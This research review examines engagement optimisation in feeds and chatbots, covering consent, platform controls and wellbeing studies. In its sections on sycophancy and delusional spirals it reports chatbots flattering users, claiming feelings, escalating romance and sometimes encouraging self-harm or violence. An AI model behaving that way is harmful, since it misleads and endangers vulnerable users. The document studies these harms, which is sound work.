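The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone, because the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user as being in the wrong. Some of the one-point gap must therefore come from criticism lowering people's opinion of their own conduct. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, and someone who feels vindicated then may still apologise later. Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

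In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday tasks with a chatbot that was objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Including the ordinary chatbot helps to separate the appeal of flattery from the dislike of criticism. Participants were less satisfied with the objective chatbot than with any other and felt less respected by it, and they trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly differently from the ordinary one.

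On this evidence, a company would lose approval by making its chatbot blunter but would gain little by adding flattery. Ordinary models may already flatter users about as much as users like, which would fit Cheng and colleagues' measurements. Flattery didn't prolong the conversations either. They averaged 3.3 to 3.6 exchanges in every group, and were shortest with the strongly sycophantic chatbot.

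### Are heavy users worse off because of the chatbot?

No trial has assigned people to talk to chatbots for hours, although the people who do so cause the most concern. In the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the five-minute minimum, so this correlation has the same weakness as those between social media and unhappiness. Loneliness may have led people to chat more (reverse causation).

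The trial adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. This removes only part of the problem, because it can't account for people who became lonelier during the month and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 Americans who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. Their model of wellbeing had this form:

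later wellbeing = a × earlier wellbeing + b × later use + c × earlier use + background factors

The value of c was close to zero for every measure, so earlier use had no clear direct link with later wellbeing. The two were linked indirectly, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were using the chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower wellbeing. Through this indirect link, use one SD above average at the start predicted wellbeing 0.03 SD lower a year later. The corresponding figure for self-disclosure was 0.02 SD.

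Less time with other people accounted for much of the link between later use and wellbeing, which fits the idea that chatbots displace human company. But the second survey asked about chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time. A person who lost friends during the year could have become unhappy and turned to Character.AI as a result, and would have given the same answers. The researchers acknowledge that two surveys can't fully separate effects that may run in both directions.

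The people in the study may also differ from the users it is meant to describe. Participants had to have been on Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters, which excluded people who tried it briefly and left. Only 37 percent returned for the second survey, mostly because the others had left the recruitment site. Those who returned had been unhappier at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who did not return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it can't fully remove bias from differences they did not observe.

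The study provides stronger evidence about how use develops. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and tell them more about themselves a year later. However, disclosing a lot at the start did not predict heavier use later. About a quarter of the participants who returned to the study had stopped using Character.AI.

Heavy emotional use seems to be concentrated among a few people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, the vast majority of which contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had many emotional conversations. OpenAI points out that harm or benefit to such a group could be undetectable in an average across all users.

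Yet a third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. The two findings are compatible because someone who asks for help with spreadsheets all year and for comfort once is included in the survey's third but barely changes the share of emotional conversations in the logs.

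### Delusional spirals

In extreme cases, users have come to believe, over weeks of conversation, that they have made world-changing discoveries or woken a conscious machine. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Many of the logs came through a support group. They contained 391,562 messages in total, and most of the conversations with an identifiable model were with GPT-4o.

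The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had another language model label the logs. Its labels matched the majority human label in 78 percent of a test sample, so the counts are approximate. About 15 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21 percent of the chatbot's messages implied that it had feelings or was conscious. Most of the chatbot's messages showed sycophancy, though the paper gives the share as over 70 percent in one place and over 80 percent in another.

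Romance had the strongest link with engagement. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages at a similar point. The chatbot was also about seven times more likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so. The analysis can't show whether the chatbot's declarations of love kept people talking, or whether users who were already in love with it were more likely both to say so and to talk for longer.

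Moore and colleagues manually checked 69 messages from the logs in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 percent. For thoughts of violence towards others, the paper gives two conflicting figures for encouragement, 17 percent and 33 percent.

The nineteen people came forward because something had gone wrong, so their logs can show how such spirals unfold, but not how common they are or whether the same people would have become deluded without a chatbot. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study has no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well.

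### Grief when a model changes

When a company changes a companion chatbot, some users react as if they had lost someone. De Freitas and colleagues report that Replika users described something like grief after the company removed erotic role-play. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, people feared that their chatbot would be erased and used rituals and coded messages to try to preserve its personality between conversations. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote of killing its staff in revenge.

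Grief is strong evidence of attachment, but people also grieve for things that did them good, so it is poor evidence that the relationship was bad for them. It does show that a company can hurt its users by removing a feature as well as by offering it, including when it withdraws a model for safety reasons. It is not known how many users grieve or for how long, because the accounts come from people who chose to report their distress.

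### Relief from loneliness

Some evidence also suggests that chatbots help people, at least briefly. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In the British trial, people's mood was about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to a warm chatbot than after a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

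Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues, in which those encouraged to use chatbots for emotional support became more attached to them but not more dependent on them. These participants also reported that they increasingly liked spending time with other people. Moore and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of chatbots, cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with adults on a waiting list.

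These benefits are compatible with the flat results after a month. A conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how lonely they are in general, and a product designed for treatment may achieve what a general companion does not. The trials also do not establish that chatbots are clinically addictive. Kirk and colleagues point out that a larger dose of an addictive substance or activity typically deepens dependence, whereas their most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off. They think displacement may be a better description for most users, meaning that time spent with the chatbot could have gone to something more beneficial. They add that reports of mental health crises point to explicit harm among vulnerable people.

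### Did any of these studies test engagement optimisation?

None of the randomised trials described here compared wellbeing between users of a chatbot trained for engagement and users of an otherwise identical one that was not. The British trial altered an open model. The experiments on sycophancy and farewells used OpenAI's models with the researchers' instructions or scripted replies. These studies isolate behaviours that engagement optimisation might encourage, such as warmth, agreement and attempts to keep users from leaving, but they don't show how much of each behaviour engagement optimisation produces.

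Other studies used real products, but they didn't isolate the effects of training a chatbot for engagement. OpenAI tracked how often ChatGPT's users returned, but its trial with the MIT Media Lab varied only the voice and the topic, not the training. Replika and Character.AI have commercial reasons to keep people talking, but the studies of their users don't establish what the companies trained the chatbots to do. The delusional spirals occurred mostly with GPT-4o, and the logs can't show whether engagement optimisation caused the model's behaviour.

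Chai and Meta each ran live tests comparing a chatbot optimised on users' behaviour with a version that was not, but neither published a measure of loneliness or mood.

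## What would valid consent to engagement optimisation require?

A product that is harmless on average can still do things to people that they never agreed to. Nearly everyone who uses a feed or chatbot has given procedural consent, usually by accepting terms of service, but this may count for very little. In *Disconsents*, a survey of consent across American law, Levinson and Pozen (2026) point out that the law mostly treats consent as all or nothing, while its moral weight comes in degrees. Consent counts for less when a person was under more pressure, had fewer alternatives, or knew and understood less. European data protection law also requires that consent be specific to a purpose and that people be able to withdraw it.

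This gives six conditions: information, understanding, voluntariness, a real alternative, specificity and the power to withdraw. Engagement optimisation makes all of them harder to meet, some more than others.

### Information and understanding

People can't consent to engagement optimisation if they don't know it is happening. Companies' terms mostly cover what data they collect and share, and leave out what they use it to optimise for. A phrase such as "to personalise and improve our services" could describe a feed ranked by how glad people were to have read each post or one ranked by how long they stayed.

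Critics of online consent more often object that nobody has time to read the terms. The best-known estimate comes from McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008). According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, they found that a typical policy ran to about 2,500 words, or ten minutes' reading, and that an average American visited 1,462 websites a year. Reading every policy would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. The privacy lawyer Daniel Solove quotes a figure of 201 hours from the same paper. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, reports that Cranor, who studies such policies professionally, doesn't spend 244 hours a year on them.

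For engagement optimisation, the time it takes to read an app's policy is a smaller problem than what the policy may not explain. Solove (2024) reports in *Murky Consent* that the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018. At that length, someone who mainly uses four apps could read all four policies in about an hour and still might not learn what any of the apps optimises for.

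*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) describes a "transparency paradox" in privacy notices. A full account of where data goes is too long and technical for people to follow, while a short one leaves out details that matter. This is less of a problem when disclosing a company's goal. "We choose posts to make you open the app more often" is short and clear, so complexity is a poor excuse for leaving it out. People may still ignore it. Solove cites an experiment in which simpler privacy notices had essentially no effect on what people understood.

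The paradox also arises when people ask what that goal will do to them, because the operator doesn't know either. For example, the bedtime reminders increased the late-night viewing they were meant to reduce.

Patients don't know how an operation will turn out for them, just as users don't know how engagement optimisation will affect them, yet most people regard patients' consent as valid. Nissenbaum argues that medical consent works because patients trust doctors' training, certification and codes of conduct, and believe that the medical system has an interest in their wellbeing. A company that optimises for engagement has an interest in how much people use its product. Surgeons can also usually quote complication rates from studies designed to measure harm, whereas the A/B tests that feed and chatbot companies have described mostly measure use.

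### Freedom to refuse

People can be subtly pressured to scroll even though nobody forces them to. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any loss of money.

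The definition fits engagement features imperfectly. Users can see autoplay, but they can't see that a company may have kept it because it got people to continue watching when they would otherwise have stopped. Telling them would end the secrecy, but autoplay might still influence them, since a person can know exactly why the next episode has started and still watch it. This is one reason to think, as some philosophers do, that manipulation can happen in the open.

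A more basic difficulty is what counts as consent. Under the notice-and-choice approach in American privacy law, a company posts a notice and treats continued use of the service as consent. But an operator that optimises for engagement is deliberately increasing continued use. The more it succeeds, the more consent it appears to have, even if users like the product less.

Continued use is also poor evidence of consent when people would lose a lot by leaving. Nissenbaum writes that staying out of social and commercial life online may leave people so much worse off that it casts doubt on how freely they choose. Many of the American students who used TikTok would have paid for everyone to leave it together, so they may have stayed because they didn't want to leave on their own, even if they didn't accept how TikTok ranks videos. A real alternative would let people change the ranking while keeping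 their account and contacts. For a companion chatbot, it would let them keep the character and its memories without receiving messages meant to draw them back.

Specific consent is hard to get without exhausting people. Solove cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally, and compares accepting such terms to signing a blank cheque. But if a company asked permission for every new ranking weight, users would get so many requests that they would click "accept" just to dismiss them. The legal scholar Ella Corren compares this burden to the one regulation places on firms, and wants regulators to take it into account in the same way. A workable compromise might be to ask again only when the goal changes, for instance when a chatbot company that had selected models for accuracy starts selecting them for return visits.

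Withdrawing consent normally affects only what happens afterwards. Under European law, a person who withdraws consent can stop a company from processing their data and may be able to have it deleted, but the influence a system has already had on them is harder to undo. For example, people who left X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. A right to withdraw therefore protects people less against changed habits than against stored data.

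### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012 to see whether their friends' emotions would affect what they wrote. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results and set off a lasting argument about consent to online experiments.

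Facebook's software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. For one group of users, the software left out each positive post with a probability of between 10 and 90 percent whenever the feed loaded. For another group, it did the same with negative posts. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The omitted posts stayed on friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

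| Posts removed from the feed | Positive words written | Negative words written | Total words written, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points | 99.7% |

The largest effect on emotional wording was 0.02 SD. Removing positive posts led people to write about one fewer positive word per thousand, and the average participant wrote only about 200 words that week. The study also measured only the words people used, and someone whose friends seem subdued may keep good news to themselves without being any sadder. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

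The last column measures engagement. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, so in that respect it was an ordinary product test.

The paper stated that the work complied with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded within weeks in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma explained that the American rules for research on people normally call for informed consent and a chance to opt out, but that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow them. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that it fell outside the university's review programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma stood by the decision to publish, but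 was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with either informed consent or the chance to opt out.

Under the six conditions, accepting the Data Use Policy was hardly consent to this experiment. Participants didn't know about it, so they could neither decline nor withdraw. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) object that such experiments manipulate content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for the people involved. The average effect was tiny, but that only partly resolves the objection, because nobody knew this beforehand and the average could conceal a larger effect on a few people. The paper on the experiment gives only one condition for selection, viewing Facebook in English, and mentions no attempt to exclude people who were depressed.

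The researchers' defenders can point out that every feed leaves posts out, so participants didn't lose access to a neutral version. Software read the posts, and no researcher saw them. Companies also run similar tests all the time, and condemning the ones they publish may lead them to publish less. This last argument is a good reason not to single out these researchers, but it doesn't show that users have consented to the unpublished tests either. The experiment also differed from a test of button colours because the researchers went ahead expecting that it might make one group less positive, as their hypothesis predicted.

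Researchers can instead observe users without altering what they see, as Ferrara and Yang did for a week on Twitter. This avoids the objection but gives up random assignment. Researchers can also recruit volunteers, as the Twitter audit did, which keeps random assignment possible, though volunteers may differ from other users.

### When the system shapes the approval

The six conditions assume that people can judge an offer against their own wants. If a system can change those wants, it can also produce the approval that its operator later cites to defend the system.

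An example with invented numbers shows how this weakens the evidence. Suppose half of the changes a system makes to people's tastes are good for them. If 90 percent of people later approve of a good change and 30 percent approve of a bad one, approval raises the probability that a change was good from 50 to 75 percent. Now suppose the system has learned to produce changes that people approve of, so that 90 percent approve in either case. Approval then leaves the probability at 50 percent, so even sincere answers no longer help distinguish good changes from bad ones.

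Philosophers call a related problem adaptive preferences. People can come to want only what their circumstances allow, like the fox in Aesop's fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Levinson and Pozen recount how critical legal scholars used this observation to attack reliance on consent in general. Taken that far, the argument would undermine almost all consent, because parents, schools and friends shape everybody's preferences. The narrower objection to engagement optimisation is that the company relying on a user's approval may also have produced that approval, and profits from it.

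With adaptive preferences, we distrust a person's later approval, whereas a commitment device lets a person arrange in advance for their later objections to be overruled. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged to be released. Someone who sets a one-hour limit on an app in the morning does the same on a small scale, expecting to object at eleven at night.

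A user's decision to set a limit should count for more than their later wish to exceed it, because they made the decision away from the screen and knew from experience what they would want later. The operator also did not influence the decision and gains nothing from it. The decision does not get its authority from having been made first, since a person who joins a strict sect at eighteen and promises never to leave is still entitled to leave at thirty.

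Even so, people sometimes set limits out of guilt, or find that their circumstances have changed, so a sensible limit would bind them only temporarily. A tighter limit could take effect immediately, while a looser one could wait until the next morning, so that users can't relax a limit in the middle of a session.

People can also consent in advance to a change in their tastes. Someone who signs up for a course on opera hopes to come to love it, and can say so beforehand. An operator that optimises for engagement can't describe the change it is offering, because it would accept any new taste that increases use. It could ask for something narrower, such as permission to introduce a user to chess, and ask again after the user has spent a few weeks away from the app. The second answer would still not be independent of the system, but it would be better evidence than a rating given while scrolling.

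### How strict should the standard be?

Solove (2013) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that the law relies too heavily on individuals to manage their own privacy. Even careful people can't do this, because too many companies hold their data and much of the harm comes from combining small pieces of it over time. Time spent on apps adds up in a similar way. A user who spends fifteen minutes a day on each of ten apps spends two and a half hours in total, but no one asks them to agree to that total.

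But replacing consent with rules about what people may do denies them the choice. Solove calls this the consent dilemma. He later proposed treating most online consent as "murky", a weak licence that regulators can override. Companies that relied on it would have duties to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting reasonable expectations, be loyal, and avoid unreasonable risk. Solove also warns that clearer consent can backfire, because companies may treat an explicit yes as permission to do more. He is writing about personal data, but the duty of loyalty would extend naturally to engagement. It might stop a company from using data about a user's loneliness to prolong a conversation with its companion app, while still letting an adult talk to the app all evening.

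Nissenbaum would look to the norms of the setting. Patients accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist, but would be shocked if the doctor sold them to a marketing company, even if they had signed a form allowing it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that a company sells as a friend should meet some of the expectations people have of friends.

However, adults validly consent to many things they understand imperfectly, such as mortgages, new jobs and marriage. Novelists try to write books that readers can't put down, and nobody expects them to get readers' formal consent. Levinson and Pozen accept that perfect conditions for consent rarely exist, and Solove argues that respect for autonomy must allow for foolish choices. If every gap in understanding invalidated consent, officials would decide what people may watch.

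This is a strong argument against banning engagement-ranked feeds for adults, particularly as the average harm found so far is small. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a company to state its goal and offer another ranking, since both give people more choice. The comparison with novels is also limited, because a novel ends and doesn't adjust itself to each reader's weaknesses. The standard for consent should probably rise with the stakes and the difficulty of backing out. A single click may be enough for autoplaying trailers, but a companion that a lonely person has come to depend on, or an experiment that may lower people's mood, should require much more.

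### A test for controls

A good control makes the original click matter less, because people can revise their decision once they know what the product is like. A control gives meaningful control if it meets these conditions:

- An ordinary user can find it without help, including at a calm moment outside a session.
- It describes in plain words what the system will aim for once the user changes the setting.
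- It changes what the system optimises for, and not only the data it collects or the look of the screen.
- Using it doesn't cost people their contacts, their history or the basic functions of the product.
- The choice lasts until the user changes it, through updates and new sessions.
- Users can make a limit hard to undo on impulse, if they ask for that in advance.
- Someone outside the company can check that it works.

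## Do notices, settings and opt-outs give users control?

A setting gives people control over engagement optimisation if they can find it, they use it, it changes what the system optimises for, and the choice lasts. Companies now offer many such settings, some because the law requires them, but most fail at least one of these conditions.

### Consent prompts

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. But this consent covers the use of personal data, usually for a purpose such as choosing adverts. Someone who clicks "reject all" on a news site's cookie banner stops some companies from tracking them, but the site can still order its articles by how many clicks they get.

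Cookie prompts cover the page, so everyone sees them, but people's answers depend heavily on the layout. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people different versions of a prompt as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, though the sample was small. Such layouts are dark patterns, interface designs that steer people to a choice they would not otherwise make. The researchers also checked 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met minimum legal conditions, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance.

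In November 2023 Meta asked European users of Facebook and Instagram to either pay a monthly fee to avoid adverts or consent to personalised ones. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that in most cases large platforms will not obtain valid consent if they offer only those two options. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, also requires them to offer a service that uses less personal data. In April 2025 the European Commission ruled that Meta had broken this rule and fined it €200 million, according to Digital Policy Alert. The ruling covers only March to November 2024, because Meta then added a free option with less personalised adverts, which the Commission assessed separately (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025).

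BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, objected that Meta showed the new option late in the sequence of screens and described it in unclear, non-neutral language, which gave users the impression that they could ignore the later steps. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that Meta would give users a more direct choice from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

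Even a perfectly designed version of Meta's offer wouldn't change how the feed is ranked, because the options concern adverts. Someone who pays to remove adverts still gets posts ranked by predicted engagement. Meta may have less reason to lengthen that person's sessions, but the offer doesn't commit the company to ranking their feed differently.

### The right to a different feed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with ranking more directly. Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms that offer several ways of ranking must let users switch between them at any time through a directly and easily accessible control. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains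 this as, roughly, a version that is not personalised.

A feed without profiling can still favour engagement. The European Commission notes that TikTok, Facebook and Instagram all let users turn off the personalised feed. Facebook and Instagram then show a chronological feed, while TikTok shows videos that are popular in general, a ranking based on all users' behaviour rather than the individual's.

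The DSA also requires yearly independent audits, but the first ones mostly checked that the controls existed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for the year to June 2024. YouTube's auditors looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but did not say how much. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence to tell whether the options had worked throughout the period. Meta's auditors reported that the control on Facebook was available and "directly and easily accessible", and used nearly identical wording for Instagram.

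A Dutch court later reached the opposite conclusion about Meta's apps. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued the company in September 2025, shortly before a national election. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), Instagram hid the alternative feed behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to their messages. EU DisinfoLab (2025) adds that the Android app returned to the personalised feed every time someone opened it.

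On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled for Bits of Freedom against Meta. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Switching feeds takes a deliberate action, so the court would not accept that moving to another part of the app was a deliberate decision to switch back. It found that making people choose again at every visit wore them down and infringed their autonomy. It ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice of feed when the user moves around the app or restarts it, and to put the control where people can reach it directly.

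Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them in about three months, on 6 January 2026, although around 4 percent of users still had the old design in mid-March. Meta appealed, but withdrew its substantive objections just before the hearing. In March the appeal court upheld the order. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) explains that the court also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million because the earlier maximum was too weak an incentive. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only the Netherlands.

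Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published how many people switch. Fabbri reports that in August 2025, two years after the largest platforms had to comply, the Commission was still looking for outside experts to help it find out. If Meta chose at random which users kept the old design until March, it could compare them with everyone else to measure how much the redesign changed the share of people who switch.

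The best figures come from X. In 2016, when the company was still called Twitter, it said only 2 percent of users had turned off its new ranked timeline (Statt, *Twitter says barely anyone disables its algorithmic timeline*). In 2023, 24 percent of the American users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment said they were already using the chronological feed. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since the second were survey volunteers who used X at least several times a month. But the design had also changed. In 2016 people had to find a switch in the settings menu, while by 2023 the two feeds had tabs next to each other.

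Switching may not make people any happier. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about life satisfaction, and found no significant effect in either direction.

### "Not interested" and similar buttons

Many people who dislike part of a feed want to remove one subject rather than replace the whole ranking. YouTube offers several buttons for this, and two studies have tested them.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers for its study *Does this button work?* They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every YouTube video. When someone pressed it, the extension activated one of YouTube's own controls at random. The researchers then counted how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

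Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right, and then used one control up to 40 times.

| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
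| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The studies' results differ most for "Not interested", probably because the button was tested in different ways. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. The figures for the automated accounts also rest on only 50 recommendations per topic and control. The button seems to work for people who use it persistently, but much less well for those who press it occasionally. Even for the automated accounts, no control significantly changed the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays.

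Many YouTube users don't know about the buttons for rejecting recommendations. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American users and estimated that 44 percent of adults on YouTube had never heard of "Not interested", and that 65 percent had never heard of "Don't recommend channel". Among those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it.

On TikTok, the equivalent button, "Not Interested", is in the "Share" menu or appears when the user holds a finger on the video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it by copying one automated account's viewing history to several others and then having the copies behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked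 them "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for a new account.

The researchers then ran fifteen longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and watched it whenever it appeared. The topic came back significantly in 11 of the 15 tests for accounts that had only skipped it, and in 5 of the 15 for accounts that had used the button. The paper calls this a relapse. Because these accounts had started watching again, the result doesn't show that the button stops working by itself. But if someone rejects betting videos in a calm moment and gives in to one late at night, the system may treat that lapse as a change of mind.

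Buttons such as "Not interested" give the system more data but don't change what it optimises for. Even on X, where "Not interested" has a negative weight in the ranking formula, the rest of the formula still ranks posts by predicted engagement.

Some people try to control their feeds indirectly. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users said they deliberately lingered on posts to teach the feed what they liked. Twelve had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests.

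### Topic controls, outside feeds and time limits

Newer tools let people state what they want in advance. Meta's *User Control* lists "Your Algorithm" and "Dear Algo", which let users name topics they want more or less of. TikTok has keyword filters and a reset for the feed. These are easier to understand than a row of buttons, but Meta's page gives no measured effects. The tools also don't change what the system optimises for. If a user asks for less football and more gardening, the system can still choose the gardening videos that will keep them watching longest. After a reset, the same system starts learning from their behaviour again. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, it needed only 25 videos found by search and 200 in the feed to raise sports betting to 44.5 percent of what an account saw, compared with 1.5 percent for an account that had shown no interest.

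Bluesky lets users replace its ranking with one built by someone else. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that shows posts from accounts the user follows about academic papers, newest first. Users pin the feed to their navigation bar, and each time they open it, Bluesky sends their identifier to the feed's operator, whose software returns an ordered list of posts. Switching feeds this way changes what the system optimises for, and users keep their account and contacts. But they have to find a good feed and trust its operator, who could also optimise for engagement. Paper Skygest's operators let people exclude their data from the research and keep using the feed, but they added the notice about data and consent only some months after launch.

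Time limits can reduce how long people spend on a ranked feed, though they don't change the ranking. Their effect depends on who sets them and how easily people can get past them. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, adults who received a tool for limiting their own use cut their time on the targeted apps by about 16 percent. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, TikTok automatically sets a limit of 60 minutes a day for users aged 13 to 17 and interrupts their feed with a guided meditation after 10 p.m. But teenagers can dismiss the 60-minute prompt by entering a passcode. According to internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, which NPR reported in 2024, the time-limit tool reduced use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

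### Steering a feed together

Users can also try to change what a system recommends by coordinating what they like and watch. Campaigns on TikTok, for example, ask readers to engage with books by marginalised authors. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses this kind of coordination mathematically. In the paper's survey of 100 people, 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided something to influence other people's feeds.

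Their model concerns recommenders that predict one person's taste from other people's. These systems look for patterns in a table of ratings and keep only the strongest, so they can miss what a minority likes. In an invented example of how a campaign could help, four readers each rate a popular book 1, two others each rate a niche book 1, and all the other ratings are 0. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is here the square root of the number of readers who share it, which is 2 for the popular book and 1.41 for the niche one. If the system ignores patterns weaker than 1.5, it will recommend the popular book to everyone.

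If one of the four mainstream readers also gives the niche book 0.9, the weaker pattern rises to 1.53, so the system keeps it and recommends the niche book to the two readers who want it. The reader who helped still gets the popular book. But if all four mainstream readers do the same, the two groups' ratings become so similar that the weaker pattern falls to 0.98, and the system recommends the niche book to everyone. Fedorova and colleagues prove more generally that the extra ratings must be high enough for the system to pick up the minority's taste, but not so high that it groups the helpers with the minority.

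They also tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, with a language model trained to recommend books. Simulated campaigns by 80 percent of the mainstream readers considerably improved recommendations for people with niche tastes and barely reduced overall accuracy.

This kind of protest doesn't threaten engagement optimisation. In the example, the ratings total 6 before the campaign and 6.9 after it, so a company that wants as much activity as possible gains from the campaign. Users can redirect the system this way, but engaging more won't reduce the weight it gives to engagement.

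### What chat settings change

Chat systems offer different controls. In ChatGPT, for example, users can turn off memory and advert personalisation, delete stored memories, keep their conversations out of future training and choose the chatbot's personality. Most of these choices carry over from one conversation to the next. None of them lets users change the model's training objective, and no major chat company appears to offer a setting that does.

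The training setting is the easiest to misunderstand. Turning it off keeps a user's conversations out of the training data for later models, but it doesn't change the model they are using now, and other people's ratings can still shape the next one. Turning off memory may have more effect, because it removes information that a model could use to infer what the user likes to hear.

Tone settings change how the model writes, and users can also ask for blunt answers. These measures may not undo what the model learned in training, since asking for frank criticism barely helped with the lenient models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained.

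For chat users, the nearest equivalent to choosing another feed is switching to another company's model. The new model may have a different training objective, but users have to guess what it is, and they may lose the saved memories and the personality they were used to.

### Does low take-up show that people are content?

Companies can reply that people leave these settings alone because they like the defaults, which is probably true of many users. In the Twitter audit, people wanted the posts in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological one. Configuring an app that takes up a small part of the day may also not seem worth the effort.

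Low take-up isn't good evidence that users are content, because many don't know the controls exist. On YouTube, nearly half of adult users had never heard of the control that worked best in Liu and colleagues' tests. Even people who know about a tool and want it often don't get round to using it, as the phone-blocking trial showed.

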